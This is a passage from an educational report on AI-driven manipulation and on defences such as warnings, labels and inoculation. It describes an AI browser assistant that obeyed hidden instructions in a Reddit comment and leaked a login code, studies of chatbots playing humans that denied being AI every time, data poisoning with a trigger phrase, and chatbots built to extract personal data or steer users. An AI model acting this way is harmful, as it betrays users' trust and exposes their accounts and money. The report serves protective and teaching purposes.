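David C advises developers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can use every tool the assistant can. He recommends limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, and repeats a rule from two other commentators that an assistant should have no more power while reading someone's text than that person has. An assistant that reads emails from strangers should therefore be unable to forward the user's files, because a stranger couldn't.

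In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), the browser company Brave described a test of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and then asked the assistant to summarise the page. The assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for her Perplexity account, read the code in her open Gmail account and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. Anyone reading the thread could then have tried to take over the account.

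The user in this test had asked only for a summary. Brave, which competes with Perplexity, staged the attack itself, so the test is evidence of a weakness in a publicly available product, not of actual victims. Perplexity changed Comet in response, and later versions may behave differently.

### Pages written for chatbots to find

Outsiders can also influence a chatbot by publishing claims for it to repeat, without giving it any instructions. A page can reach the model through its training text, which takes months and puts the page among billions of others. It can also turn up when the chatbot searches the web to answer a question, which may happen soon after publication. Publishing a claim on many sites and in many languages can make the chatbot more likely to repeat it.

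In October 2025, AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that planting content in a model's training data may be easier than previously believed. In those experiments, 250 documents were enough to make models of different sizes produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The experiments did not test whether planted documents can change what a model tells people about a war.

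The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of around 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the sites published at least 3.6 million articles a year, although few people visit them. The Project suggested that the network might be publishing for AI systems instead of people, and called this "LLM grooming".

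In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it, and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

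In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the explanation. They questioned four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered, a gap known as a data void. For example, the network might invent a secret laboratory in a small town. If no newspaper has written about it, a search for the town and the word "laboratory" will find only the network's pages, whether or not anyone designed them for chatbots.

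NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to spread and wrote a third of its requests as a user with bad intentions would, so its figure doesn't measure the error rate for ordinary questions. The lower figures also depend on the choice of questions, and four chatbots are a small sample. Neither test can show what the network's owners intended. The data-void explanation better accounts for the large difference between subjects. It also suggests that fact-checkers can help by publishing early on new rumours, and that developers can help by having chatbots point out when an answer relies on a single unfamiliar site.

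A later test found that the problem extends beyond this network. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reported the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, and loaded questions drew more of these citations than neutral ones. This figure includes state media, so it is not comparable with the 8% for Pravda sites. A chatbot can also cite a source without endorsing its claim. All of these tests were of chatbots from 2025.

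### Romance and investment scams

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks winning someone's affection or friendship, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these scams and five people whom scammers had targeted. Most of the workers were victims of human trafficking whom criminal gangs had forced to write the messages.

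The first contact is often a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. The scammer asks about work, family and daily routine, partly to find out whether the person has money and is lonely. The scammer moves promising targets to a private messaging app, writes to them every day and gradually mentions a talent for investing. A more senior criminal then takes over. The investment platform shows invented profits and may pay out a small sum, which convinces the victim that it is real. When the victim tries to withdraw a larger amount, the scammers demand a fee or say the account is frozen.

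All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their scam operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. They also made short video calls with face-swapping software, so seeing someone on a call is weak proof of who they are. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. AI services still cost more than forced labour, and the gangs kept the final stage for experienced people. But 87% of the staff at one site of about 300 people worked on the earlier conversations, which a chatbot could most easily take over.

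Gressel and colleagues compared an AI agent with human operators. They told 22 volunteers that they would text with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was actually an AI agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a human operator who had trained for six hours. Software split the agent's replies into short bursts, added small typing errors and delayed them by up to several minutes. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' manuals. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

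The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, while the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected it, but a simple excuse usually reassured them, even after it had forgotten a volunteer's name. Twenty of the 22 volunteers correctly identified the AI, but only after they learned that one of their partners had been an AI.

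The result for trust is firmer than the one for app installs. Because every volunteer dealt with both partners, the strength of the app comparison depends on how many people installed both apps. Depending on that number, a simple statistical test gives a probability of between 3% and 18% that chance alone would produce a gap of ten to four. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some volunteers may simply have found the productivity app more useful. Another ten people had dropped out before the end of the week.

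The human partners were university staff who did this as part of their job, so they may have been less skilled than a scammer with months of practice, and were certainly less desperate. Installing an app is also a far smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment shows that a chatbot can keep up a false friendship for a week with educated adults who have agreed to talk to it, but not that AI scammers would steal two and a half times as much.

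Asking "Are you an AI?" gave no protection. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to play a human, then asked each model five versions of this question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI. In June 2026, AISI published a larger test, *RealityTest* (2026), built from 3,152 questions that people wrote to find out whether they were talking to an AI. It covers text and speech in five languages. Newer models may answer more honestly, but a criminal can choose an older model or one without safeguards.

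Filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-baiting dialogues through three tools that companies provide for detecting harmful text. One tool flagged 18.8% of them and the others 2% or fewer, and every flag was for something innocent, such as a friendly joke classed as harassment. One of the tools caught nearly all the tax scams in the same test, because those contained threats and demands. The early weeks of a romance scam consist of kind messages, none of which is suspicious on its own.

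### Cloned voices and messages written for one person

Criminals can also imitate someone the target knows. Voice-cloning software needs only a short recording, which may come from a social media video or a voicemail greeting. In a typical case, a parent gets a call from someone who sounds like their daughter, frightened, saying she has had an accident and needs money at once. The urgency matters as much as the voice, because a parent who took five minutes to call the daughter herself would discover the fraud.

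In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people recordings of real and cloned voices. Listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. They were sitting calmly at a computer and did not know the speakers. A parent knows her daughter's voice much better, but she may also be frightened and hearing it over a poor phone line.

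A chatbot can learn someone's writing style from their old messages. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI built to imitate a specific person in a chat, using facts about that person and relevant messages from their history. The researchers had it play a chat game with people who did not know that one player was an AI. A criminal who breaks into a friend's account could use the old conversations in the same way, so a familiar writing style does not prove who sent a message.

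Phishing messages, which try to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password, used to be easier to spot because criminals sent the same clumsy text to thousands of people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had AI systems search the web for information about 101 participants and write an email to fit each person. The fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click the link, about the same as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic message. Each group had only about 25 people, and someone who clicks a link doesn't necessarily go on to lose money or a password. But the AI did the research and writing at a small fraction of what experts cost, so criminals can now afford to tailor messages to people who were never worth an expert's time.

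Personal details help a phishing email, even though they add little to a political argument, because they only have to make the email look genuine. For example, the email might mention a conference that the target really attended.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 put reported losses at $16.6 billion. About $6.6 billion of this came from investment fraud and $672 million from romance and confidence fraud. A victim of romance baiting may be counted under either heading, depending on how she describes what happened.

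The report did not separate fraud that used AI from fraud that did not, though news stories often quote such totals as the cost of AI scams. Even an agency that asks about AI can count only the cases in which the victim noticed or guessed. This is a serious problem because, by the insiders' accounts, trafficked workers translate their messages with ChatGPT, which leaves no sign that AI was used. The figures also don't show whether a loss would have happened without AI, and they leave out victims who never report the crime, often from shame. A teacher can use the totals to show how large online fraud has become, but should not present them as an effect of AI.

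### Chatbots that draw out secrets

Scammers can use a harmless-looking chatbot to collect the personal information they need before they ask for money. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers at King's College London randomly assigned 502 people to talk to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three kinds built to extract personal details. The most effective version got personal data from 93% of its users, and they trusted it as much as other participants trusted the ordinary chatbot. Strategies that made the conversation feel social worked best. For instance, a chatbot may offer sympathy or tell a story before it asks a question, because people tend to share something personal in return.

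*Power of Words* (2025), a study with 84 participants, similarly found that chatbots using such strategies obtained the specific details they targeted about three times as often as chatbots that asked discreetly but without a strategy. A version that adapted its approach to the conversation succeeded 73.3% of the time on average. Participants often assumed that the chatbot needed the information to give good advice, and described it as friendly. Such requests are hard to recognise because a good adviser also asks questions. A user can ask herself whether the advice would change without the detail. A chatbot that helps with a job application needs to know her experience, but not her date of birth or her mother's maiden name.

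In the largest experiments on this subject, the UK AI Security Institute had 16,000 people play social deduction games, in which players try to work out what others are hiding (Gausen, 2025, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*). Participants had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. Gausen reported that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

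The public evidence for this strong claim is thin. Gausen did not say how much more the AI systems extracted than human players did, or which models took part. In late November 2026, almost a year after the talk, AISI's blog had no post about these experiments. Players in a game also know that someone is trying to get a secret out of them, and the secret has no value outside the game. Until the institute publishes the details, the two smaller studies are more useful for teaching, because they show how the questioning works.

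### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

People can also meet AI persuaders where they expect to find other people. On Reddit's Change My View forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there without disclosing that AI had written them. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

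The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first estimated the target's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their earlier posts. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

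The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users had never agreed to take part in research. Many of them had talked about painful experiences with an account whose own stories were made up. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify the deception. The university's ethics commission had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

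Apart from the ethics, the "three to six times" figure has little scientific value. No journal reviewed the draft. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to an AI or a human commenter, and they compared carefully generated comments with ones that ordinary users had written, perhaps in half a minute. Some of those users may themselves have been bots. A delta also records what somebody chose to say in public, on a forum for people willing to change their minds. And if a comment succeeded because its writer claimed to be a trauma counsellor, the false identity may have persuaded readers more than the argument did. The controlled experiments with expert persuaders are much better evidence that AI can out-argue people, and their participants had agreed to take part.

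The Zurich case is still useful in a lesson as an example of what users cannot detect. For four months, the members of a forum devoted to careful argument did not expose the accounts, so a personal story from a stranger online is no longer good evidence that the stranger is a real person.

### What a user can check, and what to do after a mistake

The following steps are based on security advice and how the attacks work, rather than on experiments with users. They take little effort, and most don't require the user to recognise an attack.

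Most assistants list saved memories in their settings. The user should delete any entry she doesn't remember creating, especially one that describes a company as trusted, best or authoritative. Microsoft suggests hovering over a "Summarise with AI" button to see where it leads, but many people read on a phone, where this is awkward. She can avoid the button by copying the article's text into the assistant and writing her own request, although the text may still contain a planted instruction. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The answer may reveal a planted note, but the assistant may equally give a plausible reason unrelated to it.

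**An assistant should have only the access a task needs.** An assistant that summarises web pages doesn't need to read her email. She should disconnect accounts she no longer uses with it and not connect her bank account. If it can send messages or buy things, it should have to ask her first, and she should read the recipient, the amount and the text before she agrees. People who get twenty such requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, which is another reason to connect few accounts.

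For a claim about news, health or money, she should **open the cited source** and find out who runs the site. Then she can search for the claim on a site she already knows. Ten pages with the same wording count as one source. If no established outlet has covered the story, the chatbot may have drawn on a data void, and she should conclude that she doesn't yet know whether the claim is true.

**Users should confirm a request for money through a channel they already had.** If a caller claims to be her daughter or her bank, a user should hang up and call her daughter on the number in her own contacts, or the bank on the number printed on her card, not a number given in the suspicious message. A family can also agree on a question that only its members could answer, as long as the answer isn't on social media or in old messages. If she has met someone only online, she has no such channel, so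 she should not send them money or invest on their advice, however long they have been writing. Being able to withdraw a small amount doesn't show that an investment platform is legitimate.

If she finds a planted memory, she deletes it and repeats any important question it could have affected, such as the one about her father's insurance. If an assistant has done something in her accounts that she didn't ask for, she should disconnect it, change the passwords from another device and log out all other sessions. She should also look for messages the assistant may have sent in her name.

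If she has paid a scammer, she should call her bank at once, because banks can sometimes stop or recall a payment within the first hours. She should not pay any further "fee" or "tax" to release her money. Before she blocks the scammer, she should save the messages, account names and payment details. She should also report the crime to the police or the national fraud-reporting service. Strangers who later offer to recover the money for a fee are usually running a second scam, often working from a list of earlier victims.

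## Choosing protection: warnings, labels, detection tools and training

Most of the checks recommended so far are untested, but researchers have tested other protections that give users information about the AI before or during a conversation. Suppose a user is about to discuss the driving charge with a chatbot instructed to support it.

| Protection | What she would learn | Who could supply it |
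|---|---|---|
| Label | An AI writes these replies | The provider or publisher |
| Forewarning | This AI may want to persuade her | The provider or a teacher |
| Notice during the conversation | The latest reply plays on her fears | The provider or a detection tool |
| Training | How such systems learn to write and persuade | A teacher |

All four give her more information, but they have not all made people harder to persuade.

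### Labels that identify AI text

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author.

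Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label can't explain why it made so little difference.

The word "expert" may have given the AI some authority, and a plainer label might work differently. The messages also relied on facts and evidence, which readers may judge on their content, whoever wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more for messages that imitate a human voice.

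*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. This is limited evidence that labels protect people, because someone can call an argument weak and still change their mind after reading it. Measuring people's opinions before and after reading is a better test.

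*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. On 2 August, Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect, requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In the experiment, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family argued for one of 60 policies, using the most effective instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* experiments. One group saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it, while the control group saw no label.

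Opinions moved 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone noticed the label, but it gave them no new information, since at least 98% of participants in each group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

The Reddit users who argued with the Zurich researchers' accounts would have learned from a label that an AI wrote the comments, but this might not have made the arguments less persuasive. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39% of the readers who saw no label thought a human had written the message, yet the message persuaded that group no more than the group who saw an AI label. The Reddit users would still have learned that the trauma counsellor did not exist. Labels can help people decide whether to believe a personal story,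 but they offer little protection against an argument.

### Warnings that the AI may want to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Opinions in this group moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two. Participants reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not detectably angrier. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research that people examine a message more critically once they recognise that it is meant to persuade them.

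Only someone who knows the chatbot's instructions can write such a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, preprint, September 2026) tested a general warning that a teacher could read aloud. Participants learned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. They also learned that models make honest mistakes, but that someone can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may then present only one side of an issue.

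In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The model argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale. Across both studies, people who had read a warning changed their views 48.1% less than people who had not (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Their general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

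Some participants in the second study also learned which side the model would argue for. The warning with this detail reduced the change in their views by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. That is no detectable gain, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Most people can probably tell which side the model is arguing for from its first reply anyway.

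The 48.1% is hard to interpret. People without a warning moved by about 8.4 points on average, but the interval runs from 0.5 to 16.3 because they moved far more on some topics than on others. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings prevented about 2.1 points of change (0.7 to 3.4).

The percentage could also understate the protection. Someone who carelessly rates a statement at 90 will often choose a lower number the second time, even if nobody has argued with her. Because the model usually argued against people's first answers, this drift looks like persuasion. No warning could prevent it, so the warnings may have blocked more than 48.1% of the real persuasion.

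No journal had reviewed the preprint when it appeared. Both studies dealt with political questions that have reasonable arguments on each side, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so a teacher can't assume that it would still help a month later. The stable trust scores suggest that the warning did not turn people against AI in general. But every chatbot in the studies had instructions to persuade, so nobody tested whether the warning would also make people dismiss a balanced chatbot's good arguments.

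### Notices that name the technique in use

With only a general warning, users must work out for themselves when a chatbot is pressuring them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface, DISARM, that points out such pressure during the conversation. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky investments.

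About half the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure it had just used (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Participants who clicked on a tagged reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, its possible effect on them and the hidden aim it might serve.

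DISARM reduced the shift in beliefs towards the chatbot's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. The researchers chose topics on which earlier participants had moved furthest, so the reduction in points would probably be smaller on other topics.

The 78% figure for naming techniques and the 48% figure for a general warning come from different topics, models and kinds of participant, so comparing them can't show whether naming techniques works better. The first DISARM notice was also itself a general warning, and the comparison group received no warning. To measure how much the tags and explanations added, an experiment would need a third group that saw only that first notice.

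The first version of DISARM had a side panel that listed every tactic found so far. Most of the 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and hardly used it, so the researchers replaced it with a short summary.

A more serious problem is that DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plans instead of detecting tactics in its replies. The researchers had the chatbot plan its tactic and aim before each reply, and a real manipulator would not supply such a plan. When the researchers tried using a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human judges was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the two human judges was only 0.35 to 0.49, so even people often disagree about whether a reply is manipulative.

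The 78% figure is therefore not evidence about how well a detection tool that someone might buy or install would work. Such a tool would miss some manipulation and flag some honest advice, and users might learn to ignore it or to distrust good answers. The weak detectors in the PUPPET study, described earlier, are another reason to doubt these tools.

Many participants did not push back even with accurate notices. They just continued the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often moved further towards the chatbot's aim, though this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. The notices reduced participants' trust in the chatbot's ethics more than they reduced their intention to follow its advice.

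Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show whether the notices would make people leave. Leaving may be the best response to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. The researchers worry that a protective interface could instead make users feel safe enough to stay.

### A tutorial in which people play the model

Training could protect people on services that show no warnings. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which the user plays a language model in training. She picks the most likely next word, imitates example answers and then chooses between replies to earn a higher reward. She also sees how a model picks up stereotypes from its training text and how it can use emotional appeals to persuade.

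The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped to book a hotel while promoting "Featured" hotels. Participants knew that no real money would change hands.

| Outcome | After the video | After the tutorial |
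|---|---|---|
| Donated to the charity | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| Paid the chatbot that had no cause | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| Chose the promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59%) | 68 of 141 (48%) |

Fan and colleagues report that the tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96) after adjusting for differences between participants such as education and experience with AI. None of the three scenarios showed a clear effect by itself. The unadjusted totals in the table give an odds ratio of 0.64, with an interval of about 0.39 to 1.03, which just includes 1, or no effect. The result is promising but needs repeating with more people.

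It is also unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. Participants rated their own AI literacy higher after the tutorial than after the history video (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70), but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The groups gave similar answers on whether they could notice or prevent AI influence. Perhaps the tutorial's examples of manipulation forewarned participants, and its lesson on training contributed little. The video contained no such examples, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the lesson. Students who tell a teacher they understand AI better may therefore not be better protected.

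There is no sign that the tutorial made people better at telling a legitimate charity from a chatbot without a cause. It reduced payments to the charity by about 7 percentage points and payments to the chatbot by about 6, though neither drop is statistically clear. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build a general resistance that also weakens useful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

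They also see signs of discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61), though only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot. Tutorial participants also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful, but it was promoting particular hotels and may not have deserved the higher rating. Fewer donations aren't necessarily a loss, since some people in the control group may have given only because the chatbot pressed them. To judge whether a lesson does more good than harm, researchers would need to know which decisions people still endorsed later.

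Other lessons in AI literacy have had limited results. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and how to write better prompts. The chatbots then copied users' mistakes less directly, but the mistakes still ended up in the advice. In a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

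### Inoculation

Inoculation teaches people to resist a manipulative technique by showing them a weakened example and explaining it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. A teacher might show a class an invented chatbot message, such as "Only two places are left at this price, and everyone in your year has signed up." The class identifies the false urgency and the pressure to conform, then practises replying. When students meet a stronger version later, they should recognise it and have an answer ready.

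According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation also helped against arguments the lesson had not covered. The average effects were moderate, at roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations in the DISARM researchers' summary.

More recent studies have used inoculation against misinformation. In the game Bad News, for example, players play someone who spreads it, and afterwards they judge posts that use common misinformation techniques to be less reliable.

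Researchers dispute whether inoculation improves judgement or only the ability to spot techniques. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. In five other studies with 7,286 people, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped participants recognise the technique, but they got better at telling true claims from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

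Both results can be right. "Thousands of children will die without this vaccine" is emotional and may be true. A student who has learned to look for emotional language will flag it, but she still has to check whether it is true. This is a good reason to ask a question about evidence after any exercise in spotting manipulation techniques.

How long the protection from a single lesson lasts is also unsettled, and the DISARM researchers list it among the open questions in inoculation research. It is difficult to test because each follow-up test may remind participants of the lesson. Until there is better evidence, teachers should plan to repeat the exercise and shouldn't promise that one session will protect students for years.

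Most of this evidence comes from posts and headlines, which don't change when someone objects. But a chatbot can mix useful advice with pressure and switch to another argument when the first one fails. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes letting people experience AI failures instead of only hearing about them, but the support for this comes from other fields. DISARM and LLMimic both borrow from inoculation, but DISARM explained techniques during the manipulation, and LLMimic combined examples of persuasion with a lesson on how models work. Neither experiment shows whether a classroom exercise like the one above would protect students against a manipulative chatbot.

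### Why warnings worked in some experiments and failed in others

Warnings had little effect on shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels or on people who received biased suggestions while writing. They also failed to reduce the influence of sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. For some of them, a banner above the chat warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another group also read that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

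Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Neither detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so people who say they trust a chatbot less may still be influenced by it. A small benefit remains possible, since the intervals for feeling right reached about 0.2 standard deviations, slightly above the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful.

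| Situation | What the warning disclosed | Effect on influence | What someone had to do to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | The AI may have, or has, instructions to persuade | Fell by about half | Keep her opinion |
| Everyday advice with DISARM | The chatbot could be manipulative, with the tactics named | Fell by 78% | Keep her opinion |
| Shopping for a book | The chatbot promotes some books, which carry labels | No clear fall | Find a better book |
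| Writing with suggestions | The suggestions are biased | No reduction | Notice the influence while writing |
| A personal conflict | The chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong | No clear fall | Doubt her own side |

People may need to know about the AI's intent, not just that it is an AI. This would explain why AI-origin labels failed, but the warnings in the last three rows did more than identify an AI and still had no clear effect.

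Chance does not explain the shopping result well either. Even the largest reduction compatible with the data is less than a third of the persuasive chatbot's effect, compared with about half in the political experiments.

Participants might also have guessed that the researchers hoped a warning would work, and deliberately left their ratings unchanged. This could have exaggerated the effect of warnings in the experiments where they seemed to work, especially where people only moved a slider. But participants in the writing and conflict experiments also gave ratings after a warning, and the warnings had no clear effect there, so a wish to please the researchers can't explain the whole pattern.

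Two results count against the idea that warnings work only for politics. In DISARM, warnings succeeded on everyday topics when the chatbot pushed users towards something new. In a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI, which agreed with users, from making them overconfident in political discussions.

This pattern suggests that a warning helps most when someone can resist by keeping the opinion she already had. A voter who distrusts the chatbot can do that. A shopper still has to choose a book, and knowing that the chatbot favours some books doesn't tell her which one she would enjoy. Someone in a quarrel already believed she was right before the chatbot agreed with her, so distrusting it still leaves her convinced. Ibrahim and colleagues add that their warnings did not make people feel less understood, and that sycophancy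 may work through this feeling. People may also accept that a warning applies to others but not to themselves.

This account fits writers less well, since they could also have kept their original opinions. But they were busy with another task, and the suggestions arrived in the middle of their own sentences. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted a task. Interruption can't be the full explanation, because warning writers beforehand failed too. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI when they learned what values it might hold. But relying less on an AI may not protect their opinions, because in the experiments by Williams-Ceci's team, opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

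Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their disclosure worked differently for people who already supported the policy and those who opposed it. This counts against the idea that people resist by holding on to their existing opinions. No experiment has given the same warning to people in all five situations, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Teachers can choose a method to suit the type of conversation. A short general warning has the best support for political conversations, and it takes about a minute. For shopping and quarrels, students also need something to do after the warning, such as writing down their criteria before they ask the AI about products, or describing the dispute from the other person's side. These exercises are untested, but unlike a warning, they give students another way to compare products or a reason to doubt their own account of the dispute.

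### Protection that only providers can supply

A careful user can suspect that a chatbot has a hidden aim, but she can't check by reading its system prompt. Only the company behind the service can reliably disclose the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending the approach of the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisements to name their sponsors and explain any use of personal data for targeting. Those rules don't cover chatbots, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires only that users be told they are dealing with an AI.

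Few campaigns will voluntarily disclose more. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, made the campaign's methods less acceptable to participants and increased their support for penalties against it. A dishonest company could also publish harmless instructions and use different ones, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Users may also stop noticing the disclosures after many chats, which a single experiment can't measure.

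Warning users about sycophancy has not been enough, so the model needs to change. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could include other people's perspectives, or ask questions that help the user think through a conflict before it offers a view. Koyuturk and colleagues also call for changes to the systems, because training users did not keep their errors out of the advice.

Providers can also inspect what a model writes before it answers, including any plan to manipulate the user. The DISARM researchers propose using such plans to stop a manipulative reply before it reaches the user. This would not catch everything, because a habit such as flattery may involve no written plan. They also argue that a chatbot should change its behaviour when a user objects, for example by dropping its hidden aim or presenting competing views. Otherwise the user has to resist the manipulation again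 with every reply.

None of these duties will restrain a fraudster who runs his own chatbot. Users then have only the protection they bring themselves, and hardly any research has tested whether it works against fraud. The closest evidence comes from the LLMimic study, in which a chatbot asked for money without a cause. About a quarter of participants who had received 15 minutes of training still agreed to pay.

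## Building an educational module and testing whether it works

No single label or warning covers every AI service a person might use, so schools, libraries and employers may want to train people themselves. Anyone building a module can borrow from several published lessons and frameworks, but will have to fill gaps in all of them and should not assume that any of them works.

### Existing lessons and frameworks

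*Designed to Feel Human*, from the American non-profit Common Sense Media, is a free 45-minute lesson on why chatbots seem to understand people. Students learn to recognise sycophancy and three other features: follow-up questions that make a chatbot seem interested, a confident tone that makes it seem credible, and references to earlier conversations that make it seem to know the user. The lesson presents all four as deliberate design choices. A teacher should qualify that, because sycophancy can also be an unintended result of training, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

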